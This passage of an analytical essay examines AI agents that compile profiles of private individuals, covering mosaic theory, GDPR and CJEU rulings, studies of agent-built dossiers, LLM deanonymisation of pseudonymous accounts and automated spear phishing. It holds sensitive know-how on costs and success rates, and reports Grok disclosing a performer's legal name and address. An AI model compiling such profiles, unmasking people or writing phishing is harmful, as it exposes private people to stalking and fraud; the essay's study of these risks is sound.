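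*Carpenter* restricts the government, so it does not apply to a private user with a browsing agent. The Court also did not say how large a mosaic has to be, only that seven days of records were enough. Without a threshold, the mosaic argument can be used to restrict too much, because any fact might complete a mosaic, and an official who wants to withhold a document can always say so. The argument is more convincing when applied to combining facts than to the individual facts. Marta's club can go on publishing its results, but a stranger who wants them combined with her address and rota can be expected to have a reason.

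### The case for free use

The permissive view has better defences than the four-step argument. Historians, biographers and people tracing their ancestors ordinarily work by reading, comparing and drawing conclusions, and a rule against combining lawful facts is uncomfortably close to a rule against thinking about them. Journalists often expose wrongdoing by connecting documents that nobody had read together.

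The Medico case shows how a privacy rule can keep important information from the public. Medico's company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman, so the reporters had a public reason to ask about him. The Court nevertheless considered only the public's interest in what the government was doing, a reading that Schulz calls narrow. Justice Blackmun agreed with the result but objected to a blanket rule that could also hide a congressional candidate's recent conviction for tax fraud. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which lost the case, says the FBI released the files on Medico's brothers only after they had died.

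Another argument concerns equality. Rich people and large companies have always been able to hire investigators. If agents refuse to compile anything about anyone, a tenant will find it harder to check on a landlord, who can still hire an investigator to check on the tenant.

Finally, a combination of lawful acts is hard to ban. If reading each page about Marta is lawful on its own, a person needs to know how many they can read before they break the law. A vague rule would deter careful people and leave officials free to pick their targets.

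These are strong reasons to let people investigate those who hold power and to answer specific questions about almost anyone, but much weaker reasons to compile everything about a nurse. Judge Starr, dissenting in the lower court in the Medico case, distinguished the rap sheet of an "inconspicuously anonymous next-door neighbor" from that of a public figure or senior official. The Supreme Court could give little weight to the requester's reasons, because FOIA gives a reporter, a landlord and a suspicious neighbour the same right to a document. An agent doesn't have that constraint and can consider what a user says the information is for.

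The law also restricts combinations of lawful acts more often than the objection implies. Stalking laws cover a course of conduct, even though each act in it can be lawful on its own. In Finland, anyone can ask the tax authorities what a neighbour earned. In 2002, a newspaper there published the incomes of 1.2 million people, and a related company offered the figures by text message. The Finnish authorities prohibited publication on that scale, and the European Court of Human Rights upheld the prohibition in 2017, while individual tax records remained open to anyone who asked.

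An agent that declines to compile a profile hasn't banned anything, because the user can still read every page. This argument would weaken if most people came to read the web through a few companies' agents, since a refusal by all of them would then work rather like a ban. That possibility is a reason to keep refusals narrow, but it doesn't show that information is free to use just because it is public.

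### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has no general exception for public information. It covers information about an identifiable person wherever it came from, although member states must allow exemptions where needed for journalism and for academic, artistic and literary work.

The EU's Court of Justice addressed compilation in *Google Spain* (2014). In 1998 a newspaper had printed notices of a property auction connected with Mario Costeja González's social security debts. More than a decade later, a search for his name still led to them. The Court ruled that a person in his position could require Google to remove such links from the results for his name, even if the newspaper had published the notices lawfully and kept them online. It reasoned that searching for a name gives any user a structured overview of that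 person's life, drawn from information that would otherwise be very hard to connect. Google may keep the links when the public has a good reason to see them, for example because of the person's role in public life.

An agent's profile gives a more complete overview than a page of links, so the reasoning seems to apply more strongly. The remedy may work less well, because removing a link from a search engine doesn't delete a profile that someone has already saved. Chen and colleagues also describe AI tools that kept displaying details such as phone numbers after people had deleted the original posts.

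Anyone who processes personal data under the GDPR also needs a legal basis. A company that collects data about strangers can rarely get their consent in practice, so it usually relies on "legitimate interest". The EDPB sets out three conditions: the interest must be lawful and real, the processing must be necessary for it, and the rights of the person concerned must not outweigh it. Processing is not necessary if a less intrusive method would work equally well. A clinic that wants to know whether Marta holds a licence can look it up, so it would struggle to show that it needed her race results and her sister's photographs.

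Under Article 14, anyone who obtains personal data from someone other than the person it concerns must normally tell that person within a month who is using it, for what purpose and where it came from. This does not apply if telling them would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The EDPB says that this assessment should consider the number of people involved, the age of the data and the safeguards in place. In its examples, a developer with 20 years of posts by unidentified people need not contact each of them, but one that collects recent posts and email addresses from 5,000 named members of a group must contact them.

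The EDPB wrote those examples for companies that train models, and its guidance doesn't cover agents that browse on a user's behalf. Applied to Marta, the examples suggest telling her, because she is one person, the data is recent, and the finished profile would probably include a way to reach her. Article 14 also allows silence when notice would seriously impair the purpose of the processing, as it might in a fraud investigation. Notifying every person whose name turns up in a search would be unreasonable, so the duty makes most sense for profiles.

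### Sensitive facts that someone else revealed

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data about health, sexual orientation, political opinions and several other sensitive subjects unless an exception applies. One exception covers data "manifestly made public by the data subject", meaning the person the data is about. If Marta's former partner writes on his public blog that she was treated for depression, the exception doesn't apply, because she didn't make the information public herself.

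A British provision on criminal records, *Personal data in the public domain* (2018), has the same condition, that the person concerned must have made the data public. Its heading sounds broader, as though it would cover anything on the open web.

Courts and scholars read the exception strictly even when people disclose facts about themselves. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. According to Thomas Helbing's summary of his case against Meta, *CJEU, judgment of 4 October 2024, C-446/21, Schrems/Meta*, a person must intend, by a clear affirmative act, to make the data accessible to the general public. Even then, the exception doesn't cover other data on the same topic. The legal scholars Dove and Chen had already argued for a narrow test based on the person's intent.

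The prohibition extends to facts that a reader can work out. A Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, including the name of a spouse or partner, and the declarations went online. *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* (Van Bael & Bellis, 2022) reports the Court of Justice's ruling that the protection of sensitive data also applies to inferred information, such as a person's sexual orientation, which a partner's name can indicate. *The CJEU* (Stevens & Bolton) explains that the Court also found that publishing partners' names for anyone to read appeared to go beyond what was strictly necessary to fight corruption. An agent that infers Marta's illness from three innocent posts could therefore be handling health data even though none of the posts mentions her health.

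In *GC and Others* (2019), the Court of Justice accepted that a search engine can't check every page in advance for sensitive data, so its duties arise mainly when someone asks it to remove a result. The EDPB thinks this reasoning could cover sensitive data that a developer collects by accident, but does not extend it to intentional collection. That seems to include an agent searching for a named woman's medical history at a user's request.

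### Who is responsible when a private user directs the agent

Most duties under the GDPR fall on the "controller", the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A "processor" handles data on a controller's behalf and has fewer duties. An AI agent can be neither because it is not a legal person, so the candidates for these roles are the user and the company that provides the agent.

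The exemption for personal and household activities may cover the user. The leading case is *Lindqvist* (2003), which the Court of Justice decided under an earlier law with the same exemption. Bodil Lindqvist, a volunteer in a Swedish parish, made web pages about 18 of her colleagues without asking them. The pages gave some of their phone numbers and mentioned that one colleague had injured her foot and was working part-time. Lindqvist took the pages down when she learned that some colleagues objected. The Court held that the exemption didn't cover pages that an indefinite number of people could read, and that the mention of the foot injury counted as health data.

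Read strictly, *Lindqvist* would also apply to Marta's sister and her public photographs, though the GDPR's preamble now lists social networking as a possible household activity. Whether an agent's user is exempt depends largely on what they do with the result. Someone who posts Marta's profile online loses the exemption, and a landlord or recruiter acting in the course of business never had it. A user who compiles a profile out of curiosity and keeps it to himself may well be exempt. So could a man obsessed with her, at least until his conduct breaks the law on harassment.

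The exemption does not extend to the provider. According to the GDPR's preamble, the law still applies to controllers and processors that supply the means for personal or household activities. *Google Spain* supports the same conclusion, because the Court treated Google as a controller even though other people had written the pages and the user had typed the name.

A provider may struggle to argue that it is only a processor following the user's instructions. The EDPB accepts a similar argument for a contractor that scrapes data according to a developer's documented instructions on sources and categories, but a user who types one line about Marta specifies neither. The provider has decided how the agent searches, which tools it can use and how long the results stay on its servers. The EDPB looks at who actually makes such decisions, and allows for two parties to be jointly responsible. No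 court has yet settled how this applies to a one-off profile.

In its January 2026 report on agentic AI, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, said that organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop or deploy: "AI agency does not mean the removal of human, and therefore organisational, responsibility" (quoted by the law firm Lewis Silkin, 2026). The ICO also warned about purposes so broad that they permit almost anything, agents that process more personal information than a task needs, and unintended inferences about sensitive subjects. A request for everything about Marta risks all three. The report sets out early views and is not formal guidance. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, the ICO doubts that leaving governance to end users will always work, so suppliers may have to build in controls before release.

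Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many of the largest technology companies for the EU, focused on agents with access to private messages in its *Statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training* (4 December 2026). It noted that people who write to a user are unlikely to know that an agent may read their messages. It obtained commitments from several companies not to train models on private communications, and is still assessing other problems with agents.

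Some lawyers think the problem lies in the law itself, not just in missing guidance. Minssen, in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law*, argues that agents which pursue open-ended goals challenge the law's assumptions about consent and about collecting data for a defined purpose. Marta's case supports this, because she has consented to nothing and the only defined purpose is to find whatever there is. If the user is exempt, the provider may be the only party to the request with any data protection duty towards her.

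## What agents can find out about a private person, and at what cost

Practical obscurity protected Marta as long as nobody had the time to collect what her sister, her running club, her hospital and her former partner had put online. Her remaining protection depends on what an agent can find and what the search costs. Three groups of researchers published measurements of this in 2026, and the most detailed came from volunteers who let an agent investigate them and then assessed its work.

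### Dossiers on 140 volunteers

Paleka and colleagues built an agent that compiles dossiers on people from "sources that anyone can query online". The agent needs a person's name and enough detail to distinguish them from others with the same name. About 140 people agreed to let the agent investigate them, and 89 of them read their whole dossier and filled in a questionnaire about it.

The average dossier had about 12,800 words, or some 25 single-spaced pages, and 12 photographs. It cost about $100 to produce, according to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese technology publication's account of the study. The 89 readers rated their dossiers 8.2 out of 10 for accuracy on average, and their median estimate of how long a person would need to do the same work was 30 hours. Antipov's *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (2026), a report for a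 Russian security news site, adds that 12% doubted a professional could compile anything so detailed.

The median reader counted 11 surprising findings. 爱范儿 reports that 80% found at least one shocking, while Antipov reports that the same 80% found at least one fact they considered extremely hard to discover. The difference matters a little, since a fact can be hard to find and still be harmless. Twenty-seven percent thought the contents could seriously harm them or people close to them.

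All of these figures are the volunteers' opinions. Few volunteers are likely to have known how fast a trained investigator works, so the 30-hour figure is a layperson's guess. They could judge accuracy much better, because they knew where they had lived and whom they had dated. But a score out of ten is still an impression of a long document, and a volunteer may not know whether a claim about an uncle is true.

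The agent's "sources that anyone can query" went beyond ordinary web pages to social networks, public registers and commercial databases, including services that search data from past leaks. Leaked data doesn't fit well into the usual idea of public information, even though a stranger can look it up for a fee, because neither the subject nor the company that held the data chose to publish it.

### Findings that came from other people

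Several of the findings that Paleka and colleagues highlight depended on someone other than the volunteer. In one case, the agent worked out a man's home address from his family's email domain, which was an abbreviation of the street name and house number. The volunteer commented, "I don't think this is recorded anywhere on the internet." Every relative who sent a message from that domain disclosed the address, in abbreviated form, to anyone who thought to decode it.

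Another dossier described a woman as one of the children of a named colonel. She hadn't expected the connection, since "neither of us ever wrote this publicly". If she is right, either someone else had written it or the agent had inferred it from separate records. Either way, she and her father could not have prevented it by being careful.

A third volunteer read that his father had disappeared without trace from the family home, along with the town and date of the disappearance. He called this very personal and said most of his friends didn't know. The wording resembles a missing-person appeal, which a family has every reason to spread as widely as possible. A stranger could therefore learn about the son years later from an appeal that relatives wrote to find his father.

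Antipov mentions another dossier with information about a relative in a psychiatric institution. The affair that another volunteer thought was well hidden also involved a partner and a former partner.

Paleka and colleagues chose their examples because they were surprising, so the examples can't show how often a finding depends on other people. They do show how much a dossier can include about people other than its subject. The volunteers had consented to be investigated, but the colonel, the former partner and the relative in the institution were included only because someone else had consented. An agent that compiles a profile of one person will usually also write short profiles of several others that nobody requested.

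### The comparison with professional investigators

Paleka and colleagues compared the agent with three professional investigators, hired at an average of $72 an hour. The investigators and the agent tried to answer the same 88 questions about seven volunteers, on topics such as their families, their relationships and where they lived. The investigators could use their usual tools, paid databases and AI services.

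The investigators spent about four hours on each case, at an average cost of $284, and answered 55% of the questions correctly. The agent reached the same score for $16. When it continued until its average cost reached $70, it answered 78% correctly.

The 88 questions covered seven people, an average of about 12.6 per person, which can be used to estimate the rough cost of each correct answer.

| | Cost per case | Correct answers | Cost per correct answer |
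|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators | $284 | 55% | about $41 |
| Agent, smaller budget | $16 | 55% | about $2.30 |
| Agent, larger budget | $70 | 78% | about $7 |

The averages don't show how quickly answers become more expensive. Increasing spending from $16 to $70 per case produced about three more correct answers, at roughly $19 each, or eight times the cost of the earlier ones. Even these harder answers cost less than half as much as an investigator's average answer.

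The agent also answered 15 questions that none of the investigators could, perhaps more because they spent only four hours than because they were less skilled. An investigator who spent the 30 hours that volunteers thought a dossier would take might well have found some of those answers, but would have charged about $2,200.

The investigators couldn't interview anyone, visit a place or consult offline records. A good investigator may learn more from a talkative neighbour than from a week of searching, so the comparison is unfair to the professionals when a client wants the best possible investigation. It is more relevant to a stranger in another city, who couldn't have knocked on doors anyway.

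The sample is also small, at seven people. One volunteer whose life was unusually public would account for about a seventh of the questions and could shift both scores noticeably. The gap in cost is much harder to dismiss. Even if the agent had needed four times as much money to match the investigators, it would still have cost less than a quarter of what they did.

### Stated, inferred and aggregated information

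The volunteer's address in the email domain wasn't stated anywhere, but an agent could still work it out. Chen and colleagues sort what an agent can learn about a person into three tiers, according to how much the agent must infer and combine. Direct identifiable information appears explicitly in a source, contextually inferred information is what a single source implies, and aggregated mosaic information emerges only from several sources together.

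The tiers build on one another. The agent starts its search from stated facts, infers the person's habits and relationships, and can then compare the facts and inferences across sources to learn something new.

The tiers classify how a fact is found, so the same fact can belong to any of them. A home address is direct information if a directory lists it, but it was an inference when the agent worked it out from an email domain. Marta's address would be aggregated information, because finding her flat requires both the blog and her sister's photograph. Removing her address from every directory would not stop someone from combining those two sources.

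In a user study, Chen and colleagues found support for the idea that people experience the deeper tiers as more invasive. That seems plausible as a general tendency, but a tier is a poor measure of danger in a particular case. An address printed in a directory could get a woman in hiding killed, while an agent might combine ten sources to learn which football team somebody supports, which is usually harmless.

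The classification also helps explain why people misjudge their own exposure. Someone who searches for their own name sees mostly the first tier. Chen and colleagues attribute the rest of the error to easily overlooked properties of public information, including how long it persists, how readily one item links to another and how well separate items combine. Marta's race results, for example, would not worry somebody checking one page at a time, but the club has little reason to delete them, and they link her full name to a place and a date.

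IcebergExplorer, the program Chen and colleagues built to measure exposure across the tiers, reconstructed profiles with more than 90% factual accuracy. It took less than ten minutes and cost less than $3 per person, and it outperformed human analysts. The researchers judged success by how many distinct facts it found, how many were correct and how sensitive they were in combination.

### Why one profile costs $3 and another $100

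A dossier in the volunteer study costs more than 30 times as much as a profile from IcebergExplorer, though both studies report high accuracy. Most of the difference is probably due to how long each agent searches. IcebergExplorer reads only the pages that look promising in its search results and finishes within minutes. The agent in the volunteer study tests guesses, checks them against further sources and writes a 25-page document. As the comparison with investigators showed, later answers cost far more than early ones, so an agent that stops early saves most of the money.

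The people being profiled differ too. Chen and colleagues assume a stranger who starts from a site such as Google Scholar, which lists researchers and their papers. Universities publish staff pages, conferences publish programmes, and academics want readers to find their work. An agent will usually need more time to profile a bus driver who shares his name with 200 other people.

The two accuracy figures also don't measure completeness. A profile with only a woman's employer, degree and email address could be 100% accurate and still miss everything she would rather keep private. The 78% in the comparison with investigators is the share of intrusive questions that the agent could answer, which is a much harder test. The difference between "over 90%" and "78%" therefore doesn't show that the $3 program was better.

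The two prices are more useful as answers to different questions. A mildly curious stranger can spend about $3 to get the easily found facts about someone with an ordinary professional presence online, while a determined one can spend $100 to get a document that surprises the person it describes.

Paleka and colleagues write that until now "the average person was never worth the effort of an investigation". If an investigation takes 30 hours at $72 an hour, it costs $2,160, which would deter nearly everyone who is merely curious and many people who mean harm. A price of $100 would deter far fewer. An investigator might also ask a client why he wants to know where a woman lives, and could refuse the job.

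The difference in cost grows with the number of people profiled. Profiling 10,000 people would cost about $22 million at the investigators' rate, $1 million at the price of the long dossiers and at most $30,000 at IcebergExplorer's price. An employer that would never have hired detectives to look into every job applicant could easily afford IcebergExplorer's price. Chen and colleagues say that those with a motive to profile people include recruiters who screen candidates in bulk, shops that add details to their customer records, and people who intend fraud or harassment.

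Companies have begun to build such products. Lacsina's *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* reported in September 2026 that Clearview, which sells facial recognition, had been testing a tool that starts from a face match and looks for possible addresses, employers, aliases, associates and social media accounts. Someone who had that tool but not Marta's name might still find these details about her from one of her sister's birthday photographs.

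### Unmasking pseudonymous accounts

Many people write under a pseudonym to protect themselves, and often to protect others too. A woman who uses one to ask strangers for advice about her husband's drinking is hiding his identity as well as her own. A reader who works out who she is also learns who he is. Similarly, if Marta's former partner had written his blog under a pseudonym, she would be anonymous only as long as he was.

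In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues tested how well agents can connect such accounts to real names. To avoid exposing anyone who was truly anonymous, they studied 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised what each user had written and removed names, usernames and other details that directly identified them. An agent with web search then tried to identify each user.

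The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338, or 67%. It named the wrong person in 25 cases and gave no name in nearly all the others, so 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

Lermen and colleagues point out that these accounts were much easier to identify than most. People who link to their LinkedIn page aren't hiding their identity, so they have no reason to be vague about their job or city in their comments. The edited summaries still included institutions, interests and the names of people the user knew. Every target also had a professional profile that the account could be matched to. Someone who uses a pseudonym to discuss an illness is likely to be more careful, and may have no such profile.

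In two smaller sets of Reddit users, made up of academics and people discussing their careers, the agent identified between 25% and 52% of the users, and between 72% and 90% of the names it gave were correct. In a separate experiment without a browsing agent, the researchers matched accounts against large sets of candidates and tuned the method so that 99% of its matches would be right. It still linked 45% of Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile. It matched only 2.8% of users across different film discussion groups on Reddit, which suggests that opinions about films reveal less about who someone is than career details do.

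A more realistic test used interviews that the AI company Anthropic had published, in which 125 scientists described how they used AI. Anthropic had removed some details, including names, to protect them. Lermen and colleagues tried the agent on 33 interviews in which scientists had talked about their past research. They judged that it had identified nine scientists correctly, more than a quarter of the total, and two wrongly. It refused or gave no name for the other 22. The researchers had to check the matches by hand and couldn't be certain of them. Scientists are also fairly easy to find from a description of their work, since they publish papers about it.

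Lermen and colleagues argue that language models mostly reduce the work of identifying someone, using the same clues a skilled investigator would notice. In support, they cite an earlier finding that a postcode, a birth date and a gender are together enough to single out 87% of Americans. Pseudonyms still protected most people after such findings because somebody had to extract the clues from thousands of rambling comments and check the candidates one by one, and few people were worth that much work.

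A chatbot can unmask someone without an elaborate experiment. CyberScoop reports that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, revealed the legal name and address of an adult film performer who had used a stage name since 2012. She said her legal name became public only after Grok disclosed it, and that other AI programs then copied it across the internet. By then, a correction from xAI would have done little to help her.

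### Mistakes in a compiled profile

An accurate profile is intrusive, but mistakes in a profile can also hurt the person it describes. Almost 97% of the 89 volunteers who rated their dossiers found at least one mistake. The researchers also checked individual claims in 20 volunteers' dossiers. About 3% of the claims were false, and the researchers couldn't establish whether another 2% were true.

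The two figures are more compatible than they seem. Suppose each claim has a 3% chance of being false, independently of the others. The chance that a document with 100 claims contains no false ones is then 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. A dossier of 12,800 words must contain many more than 100 claims. At one claim every 40 words, it would contain 320, of which about ten would be false.

Most false claims are trivial. In one dossier, the agent listed a family cat's Facebook account as the volunteer's sister. Another dossier falsely suggested that a volunteer had exaggerated their achievements, an accusation the volunteer said could end a person's career. According to 爱范儿, 13% of the false statements assessed could have done major harm.

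The volunteers had the chance to notice these mistakes, but a subject who doesn't know the profile exists can't correct errors such as a cat listed as her sister. A landlord or recruiter reading the profile has no easy way to tell which ten of the 320 claims to doubt. The true claims make this harder, because a reader who checks the address, employer and university and finds them correct will be inclined to believe the accusation on page 19 as well.

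For the same reason, more accurate agents may reduce the harm by less than their error rates suggest. If 1% of claims were false, a dossier of 320 claims would still contain about three false ones, and readers would have learned to trust such documents more.

Looking up a single fact carries much less of this risk. If an agent is wrong 3% of the time, a user who asks one question has a 97% chance of a correct answer, while a user who asks for everything and gets several hundred answers will almost certainly receive something false. A user can also check a single answer against its source, which few people will do for several hundred.

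The harm from misidentification falls on someone who had nothing to do with the original material. Lermen and colleagues' agent named the wrong person in 25 cases, attributing one user's comments to someone else. This could just cause confusion if the comments are about programming languages, but if they describe an affair or a crime, the person named may have to prove that the comments aren't theirs.

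Such mistakes could be far more common in practice than the 90% figure implies. Suppose a user runs the agent on 1,000 pseudonymous accounts, and only 100 of the owners have left enough information elsewhere to be found. At the rate in the Hacker News test, the agent would correctly name 67 of those 100. It gave a wrong name in about 7.4% of cases in that test, and the same rate across all 1,000 accounts would produce 74 wrong names. Fewer than half of the names it gave would then be right. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that guesses become less reliable when few targets have a match, which is partly why they concentrate on methods that rarely guess wrongly.

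### How far the results apply to other people

All three studies relied at least partly on people who are easier to investigate than average. Chen and colleagues started from academic websites, and the Hacker News users had public careers. Some volunteers in the dossier study seem to have been programmers, since Paleka and colleagues mention that the agent inferred time zones from the times at which people submitted code. A retired cook with no professional page would leave fewer traces, and the agent might spend its $100 and find little.

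The selection could also bias the results the other way, because people with a secret that could ruin them are unlikely to volunteer for an investigation. The share who saw a risk of serious harm, 27%, may therefore understate the risk to everyone else. About 50 volunteers didn't complete the questionnaire. They might have found their dossiers dull or too upsetting to finish, and these two explanations would bias the ratings in opposite directions.

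The country a person lives in also matters, because an agent can only read the registers that country opens to the public. In Finland, anyone can ask the tax authorities about a person's income, while many other countries keep that information confidential.

It is less clear how much an ordinary user could find out. Paleka and colleagues built their own agent and withheld the details to prevent misuse, so someone using a commercial product might get less information, or a refusal. But Lermen and colleagues report that they needed little more than existing agents and a summary of the account they wanted to identify. The need for specialist skill therefore seems to be a weak barrier, and will probably weaken further as general-purpose agents improve.

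For someone like Marta, a ten-minute search would probably find the race results and the newsletter, because both contain her full name. Connecting her to the blog and the birthday photographs would take longer and involve more guesswork. The agent would have few facts to check a match against, so it could easily mistake another Marta's former partner for hers. People who leave few traces may get shorter profiles, but not necessarily more accurate ones.

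## How much a profile helps a social engineer

A fraudster with a profile of Marta could write to her posing as her hospital, or write to her sister posing as Marta. Both are social engineering, which means deceiving a person into giving up money, access or information. Much of it is phishing, in which the attacker sends a message posing as a trustworthy sender and asks the recipient to open a link, pay a bill or enter a password. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors each message to one target instead of sending everyone the same text, as in generic phishing.

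Cheap research helps a fraudster only if tailored messages work better than generic ones, or if he was already paying for the research.

### Uplift over a baseline

AI developers often describe the risk of misuse as "uplift", the extra ability a model gives an attacker. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares how companies define it. Amazon counts only help that goes "beyond other publicly available research or tools". Meta's threshold for large-scale scams depends on whether a model can run them for significantly less than similar black-market services cost. Both compare the model with something an attacker could already use.

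For profiles, targeting uplift is the gain an attacker gets from an agent's help over the best means otherwise available. Suppose those other means give him a chance of success *p*₀ at a cost *c*₀, and the agent gives him a chance *p*₁ at a cost *c*₁. If a success brings him a gain *G*, the uplift is

(*p*₁ − *p*₀)*G* − (*c*₁ − *c*₀)

The uplift to a social engineer is the added chance of success times the gain, minus the added cost. If using an agent lowers the cost, the uplift can be positive even if the fraud is no more likely to succeed.

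The uplift depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose, for illustration, that a fraudster gains $1,000 from each success. If he would otherwise hire an investigator for $284, an agent that finds as much for $16 gives him an uplift of $268. Now suppose he could instead buy a $5 report from a people-search site, which sells compiled records about individuals. If that report gives him a 2% chance of success and the agent's profile gives him 3%, the extra percentage point is worth $10 but costs $11, so the uplift is minus $1. With a search engine as the baseline, the agent mostly saves him time, which matters much more to someone with thousands of targets than to someone obsessed with one.

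He also saves the $268 only if he would otherwise have hired the investigator, and hardly anyone would hire one to defraud a nurse. Without a profile, most private individuals would realistically face a generic email or no attack at all.

### From a 54% click rate to 10%

*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) compared tailored and generic emails on 101 people recruited mostly through universities. The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups of about 25 and counted how many clicked the link in their email. They first released the results in 2024 as *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*.

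In the control group, 12% of people clicked on an adapted spam email. The click rate was 54% for emails written by human experts and also 54% for emails that an AI program researched and wrote on its own. It was 56% when people could correct the program's work. The program's research was accurate and sufficient for 88% of its targets. Doing the same research and writing by hand took the experimenters about 34 minutes per target, while the program did it for about four cents.

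The participants had signed up for what they thought was a study of targeted marketing emails, and had told the researchers their field and where they worked or studied. They were expecting relevant messages from strangers, which probably raised the click rates. The groups were also small, so the observed rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 71%.

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) tested people who hadn't volunteered by emailing 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, as part of its regular security training. A program searched the web for each person's email address and read the first five results. Language models then summarised what the pages revealed about that person and wrote an email from an invented sender, such as a conference organiser.

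The search found information on 4,010 employees, just over half. The researchers assigned 3,310 of them to receive an email personalised by AI. A security researcher wrote personalised emails to another 100 by hand, spending seven minutes on each and using the same information the models had. Everyone else received one of two generic emails, about a password reset or a staff survey. Anyone who clicked saw a page explaining that the email was part of the training.

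| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues report a click rate of 10.0% for the AI's personalised emails because they divide the clicks by the number of emails sent, whereas for the other emails they divide by the number delivered. They conclude that personalisation almost tripled the click rate. Their ratio of 2.74 includes personalised emails written by hand, and the ratio for the AI's emails alone is about 2.6. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from the research institute behind the study, gives 2.4.

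All these ratios partly reflect differences between the people who received each kind of email. Most of the generic emails went to employees about whom the search had found nothing, and some of them may rarely have used their accounts. For a fairer comparison, the researchers also sent generic emails to a random sample of the employees with public information. Of the 547 that arrived, 32 (5.9%) led to a click. The click rate for personalised emails was about 1.8 times as high, an increase of 4.5 percentage points. Because there were so few clicks in the comparison group, the true increase could plausibly be from about 2 to 7 points.

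Even that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of personal details, because the emails also differed in subject. Some employees may find a conference invitation more tempting than a password reset.

Producing 4,010 personalised emails cost about $120, or $0.03 each. At that price, each additional click cost about 67 cents.

The effect may well be larger outside the experiment. BIFOLD points out that the employees had received security training and knew a test was coming. The researchers also used only small models that could run on their own hardware, which were much weaker than today's best models. The person who wrote emails by hand got more than twice the AI's click rate with the same information, so better models could probably get more clicks without more information about the employees.

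The field experiment suggests that the earlier 54% click rate is a poor guide to how ordinary employees behave. It also found a clear gap between the AI and a skilled writer, which Heiding and colleagues had not. It confirmed that personalisation raises the click rate, though by much less than the jump from 12% to 54% suggests, and that doing it for thousands of people costs very little.

### Whether a deep profile adds much

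Czybik and colleagues divided the employees with public information into three roughly equal groups by the length of the profile the program had written about them. The group with the longest profiles clicked least, although one would expect longer profiles to produce more convincing emails.

| Length of profile | Clicked a personalised email | Clicked a generic email |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 12.7% (136 of 1,073) | 5.5% (10 of 183) |
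| Medium | 12.1% (128 of 1,062) | 6.6% (12 of 181) |
| Long | 6.3% (66 of 1,042) | 5.5% (10 of 183) |

Czybik and colleagues suggest that their models handled long profiles badly, paraphrasing more and keeping fewer concrete details. But the differences they measured seem too small to halve the click rate. The typical email reused 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% of those in a short one.

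People with long public profiles might instead be warier. The generic emails offer little support for this, because people with long and short profiles clicked on them equally often, but ten clicks in each group are too few to rule it out. Prominent academics might also be wary of conference invitations in particular, because they receive so many.

All of these profiles were short compared with an agent's dossier. The "long" group began at about 500 words, while the dossiers on volunteers averaged 12,800, or about 25 pages. The experiment therefore compared profiles containing a few facts with profiles containing slightly more, and can't show how much a full dossier would help a fraudster.

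In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) controlled more carefully how much the email's writer knew. They asked 180 working adults in the United States for details about their jobs, then had a language model write phishing emails using four different amounts of information. Participants rated 1,436 emails in all, scoring how convincing each was from 0 to 100 and choosing what they would do with it.

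| Information the model received | Convincingness | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace only | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also job responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

In the model estimated by Francia and colleagues, the emails with the most information scored 7.6 points higher than those that named only the workplace. That is a small difference on a 100-point scale, considering how much more information the first group contained.

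The participants knew every email was simulated phishing, so the results measure opinions rather than behaviour. Nearly a third said they would open a link in an email that mentioned only their employer, while about 4% of the German employees clicked the link in a generic email. The comparison between levels is more reliable than the percentages.

Coverage of the research has made the effect sound larger. KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds* reports that people are 2.3 times more likely to click on a message that mentions a coworker than on one from a generic organisation. That number is close to an odds ratio of 2.29 in the study, which compares the highest level of personalisation with the lowest. When an outcome is common, an odds ratio overstates how many times more likely it has become. The share who said they would open the link rose from 31.9%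 to 43.0%, only 1.35 times as high.

The kind of detail may matter more than the amount. Participants said they would open the link 47.3% of the time when the email came from a named person who mentioned their coworker, compared with 31.0% when it came from a department or organisation. Francia and colleagues couldn't separate the coworker's effect from that of other details, because all the emails of the first kind also contained the most information about the recipient.

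Details also backfired when they were wrong. One participant, who didn't use lesson plans, noticed that an email "said for me to grab my lesson plans". When participants explained their ratings, a third of their mentions of personal relevance were negative, usually because a detail was false, vague or out of place. An agent that confuses Marta with another nurse could therefore make a fraud less likely to succeed. A long profile contains more errors for a fraudster to repeat, but he can choose which details to use.

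Among participants who wouldn't open the link, the share who would report the email fell from 37% at the lowest level of personalisation to 28% at the highest, while more said they would just delete it. If people behave this way at work, a personalised campaign could go unnoticed for longer, which could harm people other than the recipient.

In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) collected public posts from 200 Instagram accounts and had five language models write almost 18,000 phishing emails from them, at a cost of less than a cent each. After about ten posts, another post added very little new information. A typical profile named eight or nine people, places and other specific things, but only one or two personal details appeared in each email, and the models invented most of the rest.

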